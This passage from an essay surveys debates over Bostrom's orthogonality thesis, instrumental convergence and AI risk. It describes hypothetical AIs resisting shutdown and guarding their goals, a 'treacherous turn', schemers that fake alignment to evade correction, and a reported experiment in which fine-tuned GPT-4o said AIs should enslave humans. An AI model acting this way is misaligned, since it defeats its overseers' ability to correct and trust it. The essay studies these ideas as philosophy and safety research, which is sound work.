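John Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, set out a version of this objection in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). In this version, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them, and those beliefs forbid some goals. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

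Danaher thought the obvious weak point was motivation, because defenders of the Humean theory deny that beliefs motivate on their own. But he was unhappy with Bostrom's other replies. He thought accurate beliefs were part of intelligence, since a planner needs to know about the world to get what it wants. He also doubted that a stronger desire could override a moral belief. If moral beliefs motivate at all, he argued, they probably motivate very strongly, because they give an agent "a decisive reason" to act.

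However, recognizing a decisive reason to do something does not always motivate a person enough to do it. A man may accept that he must report his brother's fraud and still keep quiet.

Danaher was harsher about Bostrom's reply to Parfit, which was that the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays might be irrational but still intelligent. He called this "a dubious definitional game". He thought that if Parfit's example works, it is because someone very good at planning could not keep up such an attitude. He also asked whether some goals might be too trivial for brilliant minds, just as some are too complicated for simple ones. The question is fair, but simple minds can't have complicated goals because they run out of memory, and nobody has found a similar reason why a brilliant mind could not want paperclips.

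He then suggested that nihilism might support the thesis. If no goal is really worth pursuing, and more intelligent minds see this more clearly, they might be free to take up any project. But as he noted, such a mind would have no ultimate goal, so this would support only "a kind of" orthogonality. The mind might also do nothing, as Yudkowsky had expected in 1998.

Danaher returned to the subject in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* and combined the objection with moral realism, which he thought made it particularly powerful. He still expected a staunch realist to insist that moral beliefs would prevail over other desires, but he was now less sure that an intelligent agent would know what is right. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had argued that natural selection might favor false beliefs that help creatures survive. A machine might likewise achieve its goals without having true beliefs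 about everything. This seems especially plausible for moral beliefs, since a paperclip maximizer could be wrong about morality forever without making fewer paperclips.

Danaher was inclined to accept some version of the objection, but he thought it was so uncertain, and the risks so serious, that people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

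The mathematician Olle Häggström reviewed moral realism as one of the challenges in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The philosopher Leonard Dung replied to the argument from moral realism in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*, 2024).

Dung first checked how popular the premises are. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward moral internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

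Many internalists also hold a view too weak to support the objection. Some say moral judgements motivate anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others say stronger desires can outweigh the motivation. Dung assumed a strong internalism that covers every agent, to give the objection its best chance.

He then considered a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice, but never wants to follow it herself. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Strong internalists usually accept that people like this could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges stealing to be wrong. On one account, she uses "wrong" as if in quotation marks, to mean what other people call wrong.

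Dung argued that the same is true of a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. According to strong internalism, the machine has not made a sincere moral judgement. Dung remarked that this "is not comforting", since internalism does not rule out such a machine.

His reply makes it hard to defend the premises about knowledge and motivation together. If knowing what is right includes wanting to do it, a superintelligence may lack that knowledge, as Bostrom had suggested. If knowing doesn't include wanting, an agent can know what is right without being motivated to do it, as the professor does.

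A realist could answer that the professor lacks a real piece of knowledge, much as someone who has never felt pain lacks knowledge that no textbook can teach. On this view, a mind that surpassed people in every kind of inquiry would have that knowledge. Such a realist would deny Dung's claim that the amoralist's failure has nothing to do with her intelligence, but would also need to show that nobody can plan brilliantly without this knowledge.

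*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the realist side, arguing that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AIs will agree about them. On this view, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would follow the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would depart from human values only where humans were mistaken. But *Against Coercion* also says that moral agents can break moral laws, although they cannot break physical ones. An AI could therefore be a genuine moral agent, know what is right and do something else, so the argument still needs the premises about motivation and priority.

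Evidence that an AI understands morality does not show that it wants to act morally. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that draws on 783 works of science fiction, reports that a language model understood ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario, and suggests that this challenges the orthogonality thesis. But Dung's professor would understand the scenario too. Even if the model also cared about people, its example would not show that a bad AI is impossible.

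### Müller and Cannon on two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), published in *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon developed their charge that the argument for existential risk changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. They accept that people might lose control of a superintelligence with general intelligence, the humanlike ability to deal with any subject. They also accept that any goal can go with instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal. They deny only that the two claims can be combined in one argument.

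Müller and Cannon illustrated the difference between the two kinds of intelligence with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while his general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program that knows only about the board is no threat. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and notice its power supply and the people who might switch it off. They asked why a machine that could do this would never go further and ask whether chess was worth winning.

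Müller and Cannon imagined a vastly improved Go program called AlphaGo+++ and listed fourteen thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and to consider killing everyone to improve its chances, but not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon found this distinction arbitrary.

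The best reply is in Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agreed that a superintelligence could think about promises, but pointed out that it could consider a claim without accepting it, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better is false when the number of wins is the same either way, and the program's intelligence would lead it to reject the claim.

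On this account, the line is not arbitrary. The program considers its off switch because the switch affects how many games it wins, and it would consider honor for the same reason if its opponents cared about honor. Even the general in Müller and Cannon's example gives up the battle to serve a goal she already has.

Müller and Cannon could say that keeping promises is better in itself, whatever the program's goal is. But then they must show that this is a moral truth, and that the program would discover it, care about it and put it ahead of winning. These are the four premises of the moral argument, so the distinction between two meanings of "intelligence" is not a separate objection.

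The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer could not realize that ecosystems are more worthwhile than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He later acknowledged that this answer was somewhat circular, because he had assumed that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which is part of what his opponents deny.

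Müller and Cannon do not reject the weak version of the thesis, as long as "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, but they deny that this version helps show that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, "perhaps" even on a catastrophic scale. Their disagreement with Häggström is therefore partly about whether to call such a machine superintelligent.

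### Petersen on an AI that must work out its own goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen tried to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that there are moral facts for a machine to discover. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he argued from principles he thought Bostrom already accepted.

Petersen began by noting that programmers can hardly ever specify a goal completely. Someone who tells an AI to maximize paperclips has not said whether staples count, or whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long or exist only in a computer simulation. Nor have they said whether an object still counts as a paperclip when no paper is left to clip and nobody is alive to clip it. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance but not all, so the AI would have to work out the rest.

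It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. It can judge an instrumental goal by whether it helps achieve its final goal. But if it judges its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no such standard, any change to its final goal is arbitrary, and the agent has not learned anything. Petersen called this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen answered that people do seem to learn what they ultimately want. Scrooge comes to value warmth and company more than money, and readers think he has improved as well as changed. Someone who wants to be happy also has to find out what happiness would consist of, which they do by trying to make their wishes, beliefs and plans fit together. Petersen argued that this kind of coherence can guide an agent toward a more definite goal without being a goal itself.

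He found the same kind of reasoning in a design by Daniel Dewey that Bostrom favored. The AI does not know which utility function is the right one, so it gives each candidate a probability and scores its plans by their average utility, weighted by those probabilities. For example, it might be able to make 1,000 paperclips by a method that kills everyone, or 400 by a method that does not. If it is 70% sure that only paperclips that people can use count, the deadly plan scores 300 and the safe plan scores 400. But this protects people only while the numbers are close. If the deadly plan makes a million paperclips, the AI has to be more than 99.96% sure before it chooses the safe one.

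Petersen then tried to argue from coherence to ethics. He used an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagined a woman called Hortense with the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit had described. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concluded that an agent with coherent plans has to cooperate with its future selves, which Hortense fails to do.

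It is unclear what counts as a future self for software. An AI might copy itself, swap memories with other AIs or replace most of its design. Bostrom had suggested that it might sometimes be better to identify such minds by the goals they carry forward, which he called "teleological threads". An AI would then treat any successor that shared its goal much as it treated its future self.

Petersen added that these threads also run backward. The AI's designers aimed it at something, so to understand its goal it has to consider what they wanted. It could guess why people want paperclips, and would conclude that they meant useful ones. Even if its designer were a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, other people's goals would have shaped hers, and Petersen thought the AI would find no sharp line between her goals and anyone else's. It would then look for the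 most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which he thought was at least very close to ethical reasoning.

The backward step is the least convincing. Children can know exactly what their parents wanted them to become and coherently want something else. Likewise, an AI would be guided by its designers' intentions only if it already wanted to follow them. Petersen himself mentioned the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. Two people's goals can also differ without a sharp line between them, just as noon differs from midnight though no sharp line separates day from night.

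Petersen also considered an AI with a simple goal. Programmers might describe a paperclip so precisely, down to its alloy, shape and size, that the AI had almost nothing to work out. He was "a bit inclined" to think that no superintelligence could have such a simple goal, because a mind with so many ways of acting might need a goal with complicated content. But he wrote that "we would still be in serious trouble" if one could.

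He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. (Six independent steps, each about 82% likely, would give that result.) His main argument is about what AIs with complicated goals would probably do. It would refute the weak version only if he was also right that simple goals are impossible.

### Can an agent have a reason to change its final goal?

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig thought Petersen had conceded too much. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he argued that even a precise technical description depends on a theory of the world. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If an AI discovered that current physics was wrong, it would have to decide what its instructions now meant, just as people today would be puzzled by an instruction about the aether. Courts have a similar problem with old constitutions,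 where they must decide whether to follow what the drafters meant at the time or what the drafters would have meant if they had known more.

This is a good reason to doubt that designers could make an AI's goal permanent, but it does not show that the AI's new interpretation of that goal would be kinder than the old one.

Totschnig's more ambitious argument was about whether an AI would regard its goal as valid. Bostrom and others had argued that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal from change. Totschnig replied that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand goals, including that a goal matters only if some value supports it. It would therefore abandon a goal that had no such support. He thought this was true whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. He concluded that people need not fear a paperclip maximizer,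 but also cannot hope to control an AI as intelligent as themselves.

But an agent can want something without believing that any value supports it. A stamp collector may agree that stamps are unimportant and still want the one missing from his album. A paperclip maximizer that found its goal groundless would have a reason to give it up only if it already cared about having well-grounded goals. Totschnig's argument therefore depends on something like the premise about motivation, extended from morality to goals in general.

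If the argument succeeded, it would threaten the weak version, because no generally intelligent mind could keep a goal it considered groundless. But Totschnig's stated aim was only to show that an AI *can* choose its own final goals, and Bostrom could accept that.

Totschnig also objected that his opponents imagine future AI as similar to today's limited machines. In a blog post on the paper, the Swedish ethicist Segerdahl (2022) pointed out that Totschnig replaces one image projected onto future AI with another, that of general human intelligence. Segerdahl wondered whether people should be looking for the right image to project at all. His worry applies to everyone in this debate who uses human reflection as evidence, since humans are only one kind of mind.

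An AI could also have a reason to change its final goal that is unrelated to whether the goal is worthwhile. Häggström imagined a paperclip maximizer captured by a stronger AI that can read its code and wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximizer adopts the same goal, and threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds if not. The maximizer agrees because doing so leads to more paperclips.

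In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström took this idea further. They suggested that AIs in highly competitive surroundings might end up with nearly the same utility function, chosen for its good influence on how others treat them. They saw this as a conflict with a strong orthogonality thesis, because an agent's intelligence would affect its goals. Their argument threatens the claim that intelligence and goals can vary freely, but not the existence claim, since an AI with no powerful rivals would not face this pressure. They added that their analysis did not weaken the arguments about risk.

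In his earlier review, Häggström considered three challenges besides moral realism. One concerned goals that lead to contradictions by referring to themselves, and another concerned the messiness of human motives. The third came from the physicist Max Tegmark, who had worried, as Totschnig later did, that a goal might lose its meaning once an AI understood physics better. Häggström found all four "far from conclusive", but saw them as a reason to be humble about predicting what an AI would want.

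### Does a mind need decent values to become intelligent?

Some philosophers think intelligence and morality are connected through the way minds learn. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence might depend on each other. Railton cited evidence that psychopaths have problems with thinking as well as with morality. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral responses without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

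Dung answered that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from the ability to reason about morality. That does not fully answer Railton. A child may come to care about other people while learning to understand them, and an AI might do the same before it had any settled goal to protect.

Dung addressed this possibility later in the paper, arguing that a critic has to show that an agent needs particular goals to learn particular skills. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for good results, provided some evidence against such a need. Researchers can train AIs to be excellent at collecting almost any reward that isn't too rare. Some AIs trained on video games have learned to score points by going around in circles, which takes skill but serves no sensible purpose. But Dung admitted that a video game is much simpler than the real world,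 and he left open whether just any reward could produce an AI that is good at a wide range of complicated real tasks.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that knowledge and values are not separate in language models, which learn both from human writing. It also argues that if someone asked a model to plan a paperclip factory, nothing in its training would lead it to suggest turning living tissue into paperclips, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's example.

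Even if that is right, it only describes what one kind of training tends to produce. People could train a model on different text, or reward it for something else afterwards. Railton's suggestion is also limited, because he does not claim that every possible way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. Both arguments are therefore about which goals an intelligent AI is likely to have, and neither contradicts the weak version.

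### What realists and anti-realists should conclude

Häggström gave the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to four premises that together imply a superintelligence would have to act morally. Someone who rejects any one of them can accept the orthogonality thesis, but their reasons will differ depending on which one they reject.

| View | Premise rejected | What it implies about a superintelligent paperclip maximizer |
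|---|---|---|
| There are no objective moral truths | Truth | No moral fact could make it change its mind |
| There are moral truths, but a superintelligence might not know them | Knowledge | It could do wrong without knowing it |
| Moral truths motivate only those who already care | Motivation | It could know that it was doing wrong and not care |
| Moral truths motivate everyone, but other desires can be stronger | Priority | It could make paperclips with some reluctance, so paperclips would not be its only concern |
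| All four premises are true of every possible mind | None | It could not exist, unless morality favored paperclips |

An anti-realist can reject the moral argument at once, but this does not prove the orthogonality thesis, because Petersen's and Railton's arguments do not depend on objective moral truths and still need an answer. Anti-realists can also believe that moral judgements always motivate. If calling an act wrong simply expresses disapproval of it, a machine that disapproves of nothing makes no moral judgements, however much it knows.

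Müller and Cannon suggested that someone who thinks no goal is better than another could only call extinction a risk "in my ethics", and could not argue about it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström, who is skeptical of moral realism, replied that he discusses the merits of ethical views almost every day. Two people who want humanity to survive can agree that extinction would be a disaster without settling whether that is objectively true.

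Realists have more to work out, because realism is only one of the four premises. To use invented numbers, a realist might be 90% sure that there are moral truths, and give the premises about knowledge, motivation and priority chances of 80%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 14%. If the risk of disaster would otherwise be 20%, this reduces it to about 17%. Häggström similarly argued that uncertainty about the moral argument lowers the risk without removing it.

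The calculation also assumes that morality requires a superintelligence to spare people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that had to act on this would turn everything it could reach, including human brains, into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the AI converts the other hundred billion or so galaxies. But designers could arrange this only if they could choose the AI's goals. If the moral argument is sound, an AI that knew pleasure was all that mattered would convert the Milky Way too.

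## What does the weak thesis leave open about the AI systems people build?

Suppose that every argument against Bostrom's thesis fails, and a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could exist. Nobody would yet know how likely people are to build one. Bostrom limited the thesis to logical possibility in a footnote, so anyone who wants to use it in a warning about real machines has to add at least three premises:

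1. Difficulty: people will probably fail to give a powerful AI the goals they want it to have.
2. Instrumental convergence: an AI with almost any other goal would have reasons to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering.
3. Power: the AI would be capable enough to succeed.

In an invented example, someone gives these premises chances of 40%, 80% and 50%, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance of disaster by this route is then 16%. Being certain of the orthogonality thesis does not raise that figure. The thesis matters because someone who thinks every superintelligence becomes benevolent would put the first number at zero. But an optimist about engineering could accept the thesis completely, put the first number at 2%, keep the other two, and get a risk of 0.8%.

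### Why different goals lead to the same means

Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence at much greater length than for orthogonality. He claimed that some instrumental goals help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. He credited the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written in 2008 about the "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

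Self-preservation is one of these goals. An AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the next thousand years can make more of them if it still exists, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It has a similar reason to keep its final goal from changing. Bostrom thought that keeping the goal was more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy is working toward the same goal.

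Bostrom also listed better thinking, better technology and more resources as means to many goals. All of these take time or resources to acquire, so an agent will not always want more of them. An AI with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom compared this to the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and then digests part of its own brain. Information is also useless as a means if it could never change what the agent does. A paperclip maker choosing between two mines has a reason to pay for a survey only if some result would change its choice.

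Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would want far more resources than it seemed to need. Even if it cared about only one planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defenses around that planet and computers to plan its affairs there. Getting this material would take little effort, because a single spacecraft that could copy itself could start colonizing a large part of the universe.

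Impatience would not necessarily stop the AI from launching probes. Suppose it values anything it gets a century from now at half of what it would be worth today, and that a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 100 units a century after launch. The return is then worth 50 times the resources used. If the AI plans to launch another probe in a thousand years, both the resources used and the return are worth about a thousandth as much to it today, so the ratio is still 50 to 1.

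An AI with a kind goal, such as curing every disease, would have many of the same reasons to acquire resources, including laboratories and computers. Instrumental convergence makes an AI dangerous when its final goal gives too little weight to the people who own those resources or might get in its way. The argument therefore also needs the premise that it is difficult to give an AI a goal that gives those people enough weight.

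In a long review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) objected that nobody knows how wide Bostrom's "wide range" is. It might cover 90% of the AIs that are likely to exist, or 0.01%. He also doubted that AIs that protect their goals would outcompete AIs that do not, because an AI willing to design any successor has more options than one that insists on passing on its own goal.

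That is a good reason to doubt that goals would stay fixed under competition, but a weaker reason to doubt that AIs would seek resources. The winners of Goertzel's contest would be AIs that keep building more powerful successors, which would presumably take a lot of material and energy. Goertzel had also argued, in a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, that Omohundro's drives would appear only if many separate AIs competed for resources. Bostrom's version does not require such competition. His case for unlimited expansion is clearest for an AI without rivals, and he wrote that competition would complicate it in ways nobody yet fully understood.

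### Which premise carries the argument?

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014), a seven-page case for general readers, does not use the orthogonality thesis as one of its main steps. It starts with power, and gives two reasons why AI might overtake people suddenly. The first is a "computing overhang". Suppose researchers finish a program for general intelligence twenty years after building a computer that could run it, and computers double in power every two years. By then, a computer of the same price could run about a thousand copies. The second reason is that an AI as good as its makers at designing AI could improve itself, and then use its greater ability to improve itself again.

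The rest of the argument that AI would be dangerous depends mostly on instrumental convergence. Muehlhauser and Bostrom used it to explain why an AI would want to improve itself and why it would threaten people. They wrote that a superintelligence with "almost any final goal", such as solving the Riemann hypothesis, would want the resources people depend on. One sentence in Bostrom's 2012 paper was almost as sweeping, but the paper's formal statement claimed only that "many intelligent agents" were likely to pursue such instrumental goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom said little at this stage about how hard it would be to put human values into an AI, except that it is "challenging" but may be possible.

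They mentioned orthogonality only in answering people who expect smarter AIs to be more moral. They called the supposed connection between intelligence and morality "sheer anthropomorphism" and pointed out that some people are clever and wicked, while others are neither. These examples show that the connection is not strict. Smarter people could still be more moral on average, just as tall people are better at basketball on average even though some are bad at it. They would have needed other evidence to show that there is no connection at all.

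Their later answers do more to support the premise about difficulty. Economic competition rewards speed, so a careful team may have careless rivals. They also didn't want designers simply to copy the values people have now. If the ancient Greeks had done that, their machines might have preserved slavery. Designers would have to give an AI something harder to define, such as the values people would have if they knew more and were wiser.

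In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rely much more on the difficulty of giving AIs the preferences we want. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response, their central claim is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. The orthogonality thesis plays a small part in this argument, as a reply to the hope that the AI would develop better preferences as it became more intelligent.

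Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim with an analogy to natural selection, which favored people who left many descendants yet produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers no evidence for its thesis and no testable theory. The analogy is some evidence, because it shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. But one example cannot show how often this happens or how large the mismatch will be. Natural selection also had no developers who could notice an unwanted preference and train it away. Researchers can't yet test what a superintelligence would do, but they can test whether training gives smaller systems the goals their developers intended.

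### From "possible" to "almost sure"

Critics have long complained that people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls this a motte and bailey, in which people advance a bold claim (the bailey) but retreat to a more defensible one (the motte) when challenged. Here the motte is the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible. The bailey consists of two bolder claims, that there is a substantial chance of one and that we can't infer anything about an AI's goals from its intelligence.

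The post's author ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The author admits that the wording of the first poll and a comment on the second may have influenced the results. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, and the author guesses that anywhere from 20% to 80% of the effective altruists who know the thesis share it.

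In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel gave an example of someone retreating from a strong claim to a weaker one that is easier to defend. As he remembered it, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told students at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on a careful theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was planning to build a random mind, and that he and others wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly humanlike design, then raise it with care. Salamon replied that the risk was still not zero, so people should be very careful.

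This is Goertzel's paraphrase of an argument he was in, so it may not be fair to Salamon. But Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, did not dispute the general complaint. He wrote that the "Scary Idea" was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute", and that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He planned to try to formalize it himself, then write up an argument for whatever he ended up believing.

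The reply Goertzel attributed to Salamon was reasonable in itself, because a 2% chance of losing everything can justify a lot of caution. But someone who thinks the chance is 2% might ask Goertzel to add safeguards, while someone who thinks it is 98% would ask him to stop.

By 2015 Goertzel was making the same complaint about Bostrom. He wrote that thermodynamics in principle allows a person's head to rearrange itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He thought Bostrom's book repeatedly moved from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Bostrom titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought it argued only that doom was plausible. Goertzel also conceded that Bostrom never states outright that an AI built by ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. His own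 estimate that the odds of this are "not that high" was equally a judgement.

Defenders of the thesis answer that it was meant only to rebut the idea that intelligence automatically brings benevolence. It does not show that AI systems will cause harm, but it is the right reply to people who neglect precautions because they assume an intelligent system will be benevolent. This is a good defense of the thesis as Bostrom stated it, and it matches how he and Muehlhauser used it in 2014. Someone who cites the thesis as a reason to expect disaster still needs the other premises.

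### Counting the goals that training could produce

A newer, similar argument to the one about random minds concerns the many goals a trained AI might have. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, has discussed whether an AI might become a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims so it can seek power later. A schemer could have a very wide range of goals, while an AI that behaves well in training without scheming needs fairly specific ones. So, other things being equal, training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

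Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. Their example was a network that researchers had trained on 992 problems, each adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A rule can get all 992 training problems right and still give any answers to the rest. If training picked one of these rules at random, it would have about a 1 in 10^43 chance of getting ten out of ten new problems right. But the network learned to solve addition problems it had not seen.

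Belrose and Pope described an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. Ordinary training avoided these networks, even though they were often close to the ones it finds. Belrose and Pope argued that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome as equally likely without a reason, since the same reasoning could give any event a 50% chance because it either happens or it doesn't. They put the chance that scheming will arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

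Belrose and Pope also doubted that a trained AI has a goal stored in one part and a planner in another. For example, a hospital's AI might propose many treatment plans, then pick the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considered enough plans, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope did not expect it to blackmail the managers into canceling surgery, because the second program learned its ratings from ordinary medical plans. Their reasoning is plausible for that system, but it is less informative about an AI that understands what a lawsuit is and plans to prevent one.

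A reader's comment on the essay gives a better reply. A network that has learned the wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers as soon as somebody tests it on new problems. A schemer would give the right answers on every test to avoid correction, whatever its goal was, so the tests would reveal little about that goal. The reader also argued that a sensible count gives more weight to simple rules, since many different settings of a network can produce the same simple rule. Such a count correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, but it doesn't show that the simplest goal is the one the developers want.

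This reply assumes an AI that can already deceive people over a long period, as the reader acknowledged. For weaker systems, Belrose and Pope have the stronger argument, and there is evidence to support it. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains that an AI might not aim at what its developers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training." Another reader of the essay answered with a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. But when the researchers moved the coin in just a few percent of the training games, the AI learned to look for it.

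### When the same training produces goals and skills

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, raised a related doubt in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Even if any goal could go with any level of intelligence, developers might not give an AI its skills and goals separately, because in machine learning the same training usually shapes both. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot only for removing dust, and the robot throws out the ornaments. The robot's bad goal makes it bad at cleaning houses, so the company must improve that goal before it can sell the robot.

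On this view, progress on goals would tend to keep up with progress on skills, because customers want both. This is a good argument about faults that show up early. The best reply is that an AI might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong enough to get its way, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". A robot that knew its owners would return it if it broke anything might look after the ornaments perfectly without valuing them. Goertzel saw no reason to think such turns especially likely, and suggested that researchers could study AIs less intelligent than people to find the conditions that cause them.

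Skills and goals can also be hard to separate once training is over. As *Orthogonality is expensive* argues, keeping them apart takes a lot of computation, so many AIs learn directly which actions earn a particular reward. Goertzel had made a similar point about computation to question whether some highly intelligent AIs with strange goals could exist. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he considered an AI whose goal was to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so he thought real minds would also rely on processes that have no explicit goal, and might drift away from such a "stupid" goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Muehlhauser had already said that the goal was stupid only by the standards of someone who did not share it, and that he did not expect the AI to change it. He did not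 respond to the point about computation, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Goertzel also fairly complained that the institute had no rigorous argument that such an AI was possible in the real world.

The most general objection of this kind comes from Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Taylor thinks that as minds become more intelligent, their goals change in ways that depend partly on their intelligence, but they need not all end up with the same goal. Taylor therefore rejects both the picture on Bostrom's graph, where an AI could move straight along the intelligence axis while its goal stays fixed, and the view that all intelligent minds end up with the same goal, which would appear as lines meeting at a point.

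One of her reasons extends the worry, which Tegmark and Totschnig also raised, that a better understanding of the world could leave a goal without a clear meaning. Nobody has a satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts. Another reason is that very intelligent minds should tend to have more consistent goals, because simple minds cannot manage perfectly consistent preferences and others can exploit an intelligent mind whose preferences are inconsistent.

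She also argued that behavior does not show how much of a choice comes from beliefs and how much from values. Suppose two people each pay $15 to insure a bicycle. One thinks there is a 10% chance of theft and that losing the bicycle would be as bad as losing $200. The other thinks the chance is 20% and the loss only as bad as losing $100. Without insurance, each faces an expected loss equivalent to $20, so both buy it. If greater intelligence changes beliefs, and nobody can cleanly separate beliefs from values, it is hard to be sure the values stayed the same. But the two people might still have definite and different values that an observer can't identify from this choice alone.

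These arguments mainly challenge Yudkowsky's strong version, under which no tractable goal involves extra difficulty. Taylor thought they also cast some doubt on the weak version. But making as many paperclips as possible is a consistent goal, and a mind that understood physics perfectly could still recognize bent pieces of wire. A reply to *The Obliqueness Thesis* argues that choosing an AI's values seems "as important as ever" unless all mature superintelligences must end up with the same ones. If an AI's goals change as it becomes more intelligent, developers may have a harder job, because they need to know what the goals will become.

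### Experiments on trained models

Experiments on today's models cannot refute the weak thesis, which is about all possible agents. Even if no current model had a particular combination of intelligence and goals, that combination could still be possible. But researchers can study whether values are correlated with capability in systems that learned from human writing, which bears directly on Garfinkel's question.

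Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On eight questions the researchers selected about other subjects, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code was not enough to cause it.

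The model could still hold a coherent conversation, which suggests that training can make a capable system's apparent values much worse without destroying its abilities. That fits the orthogonality thesis, but the experiment also counts against the idea that developers can change one aim without affecting the others. Human writing presumably connects secretly harming a customer with other kinds of bad behavior, and the model seems to have learned that connection. An AI that had never learned from people might not make that connection.

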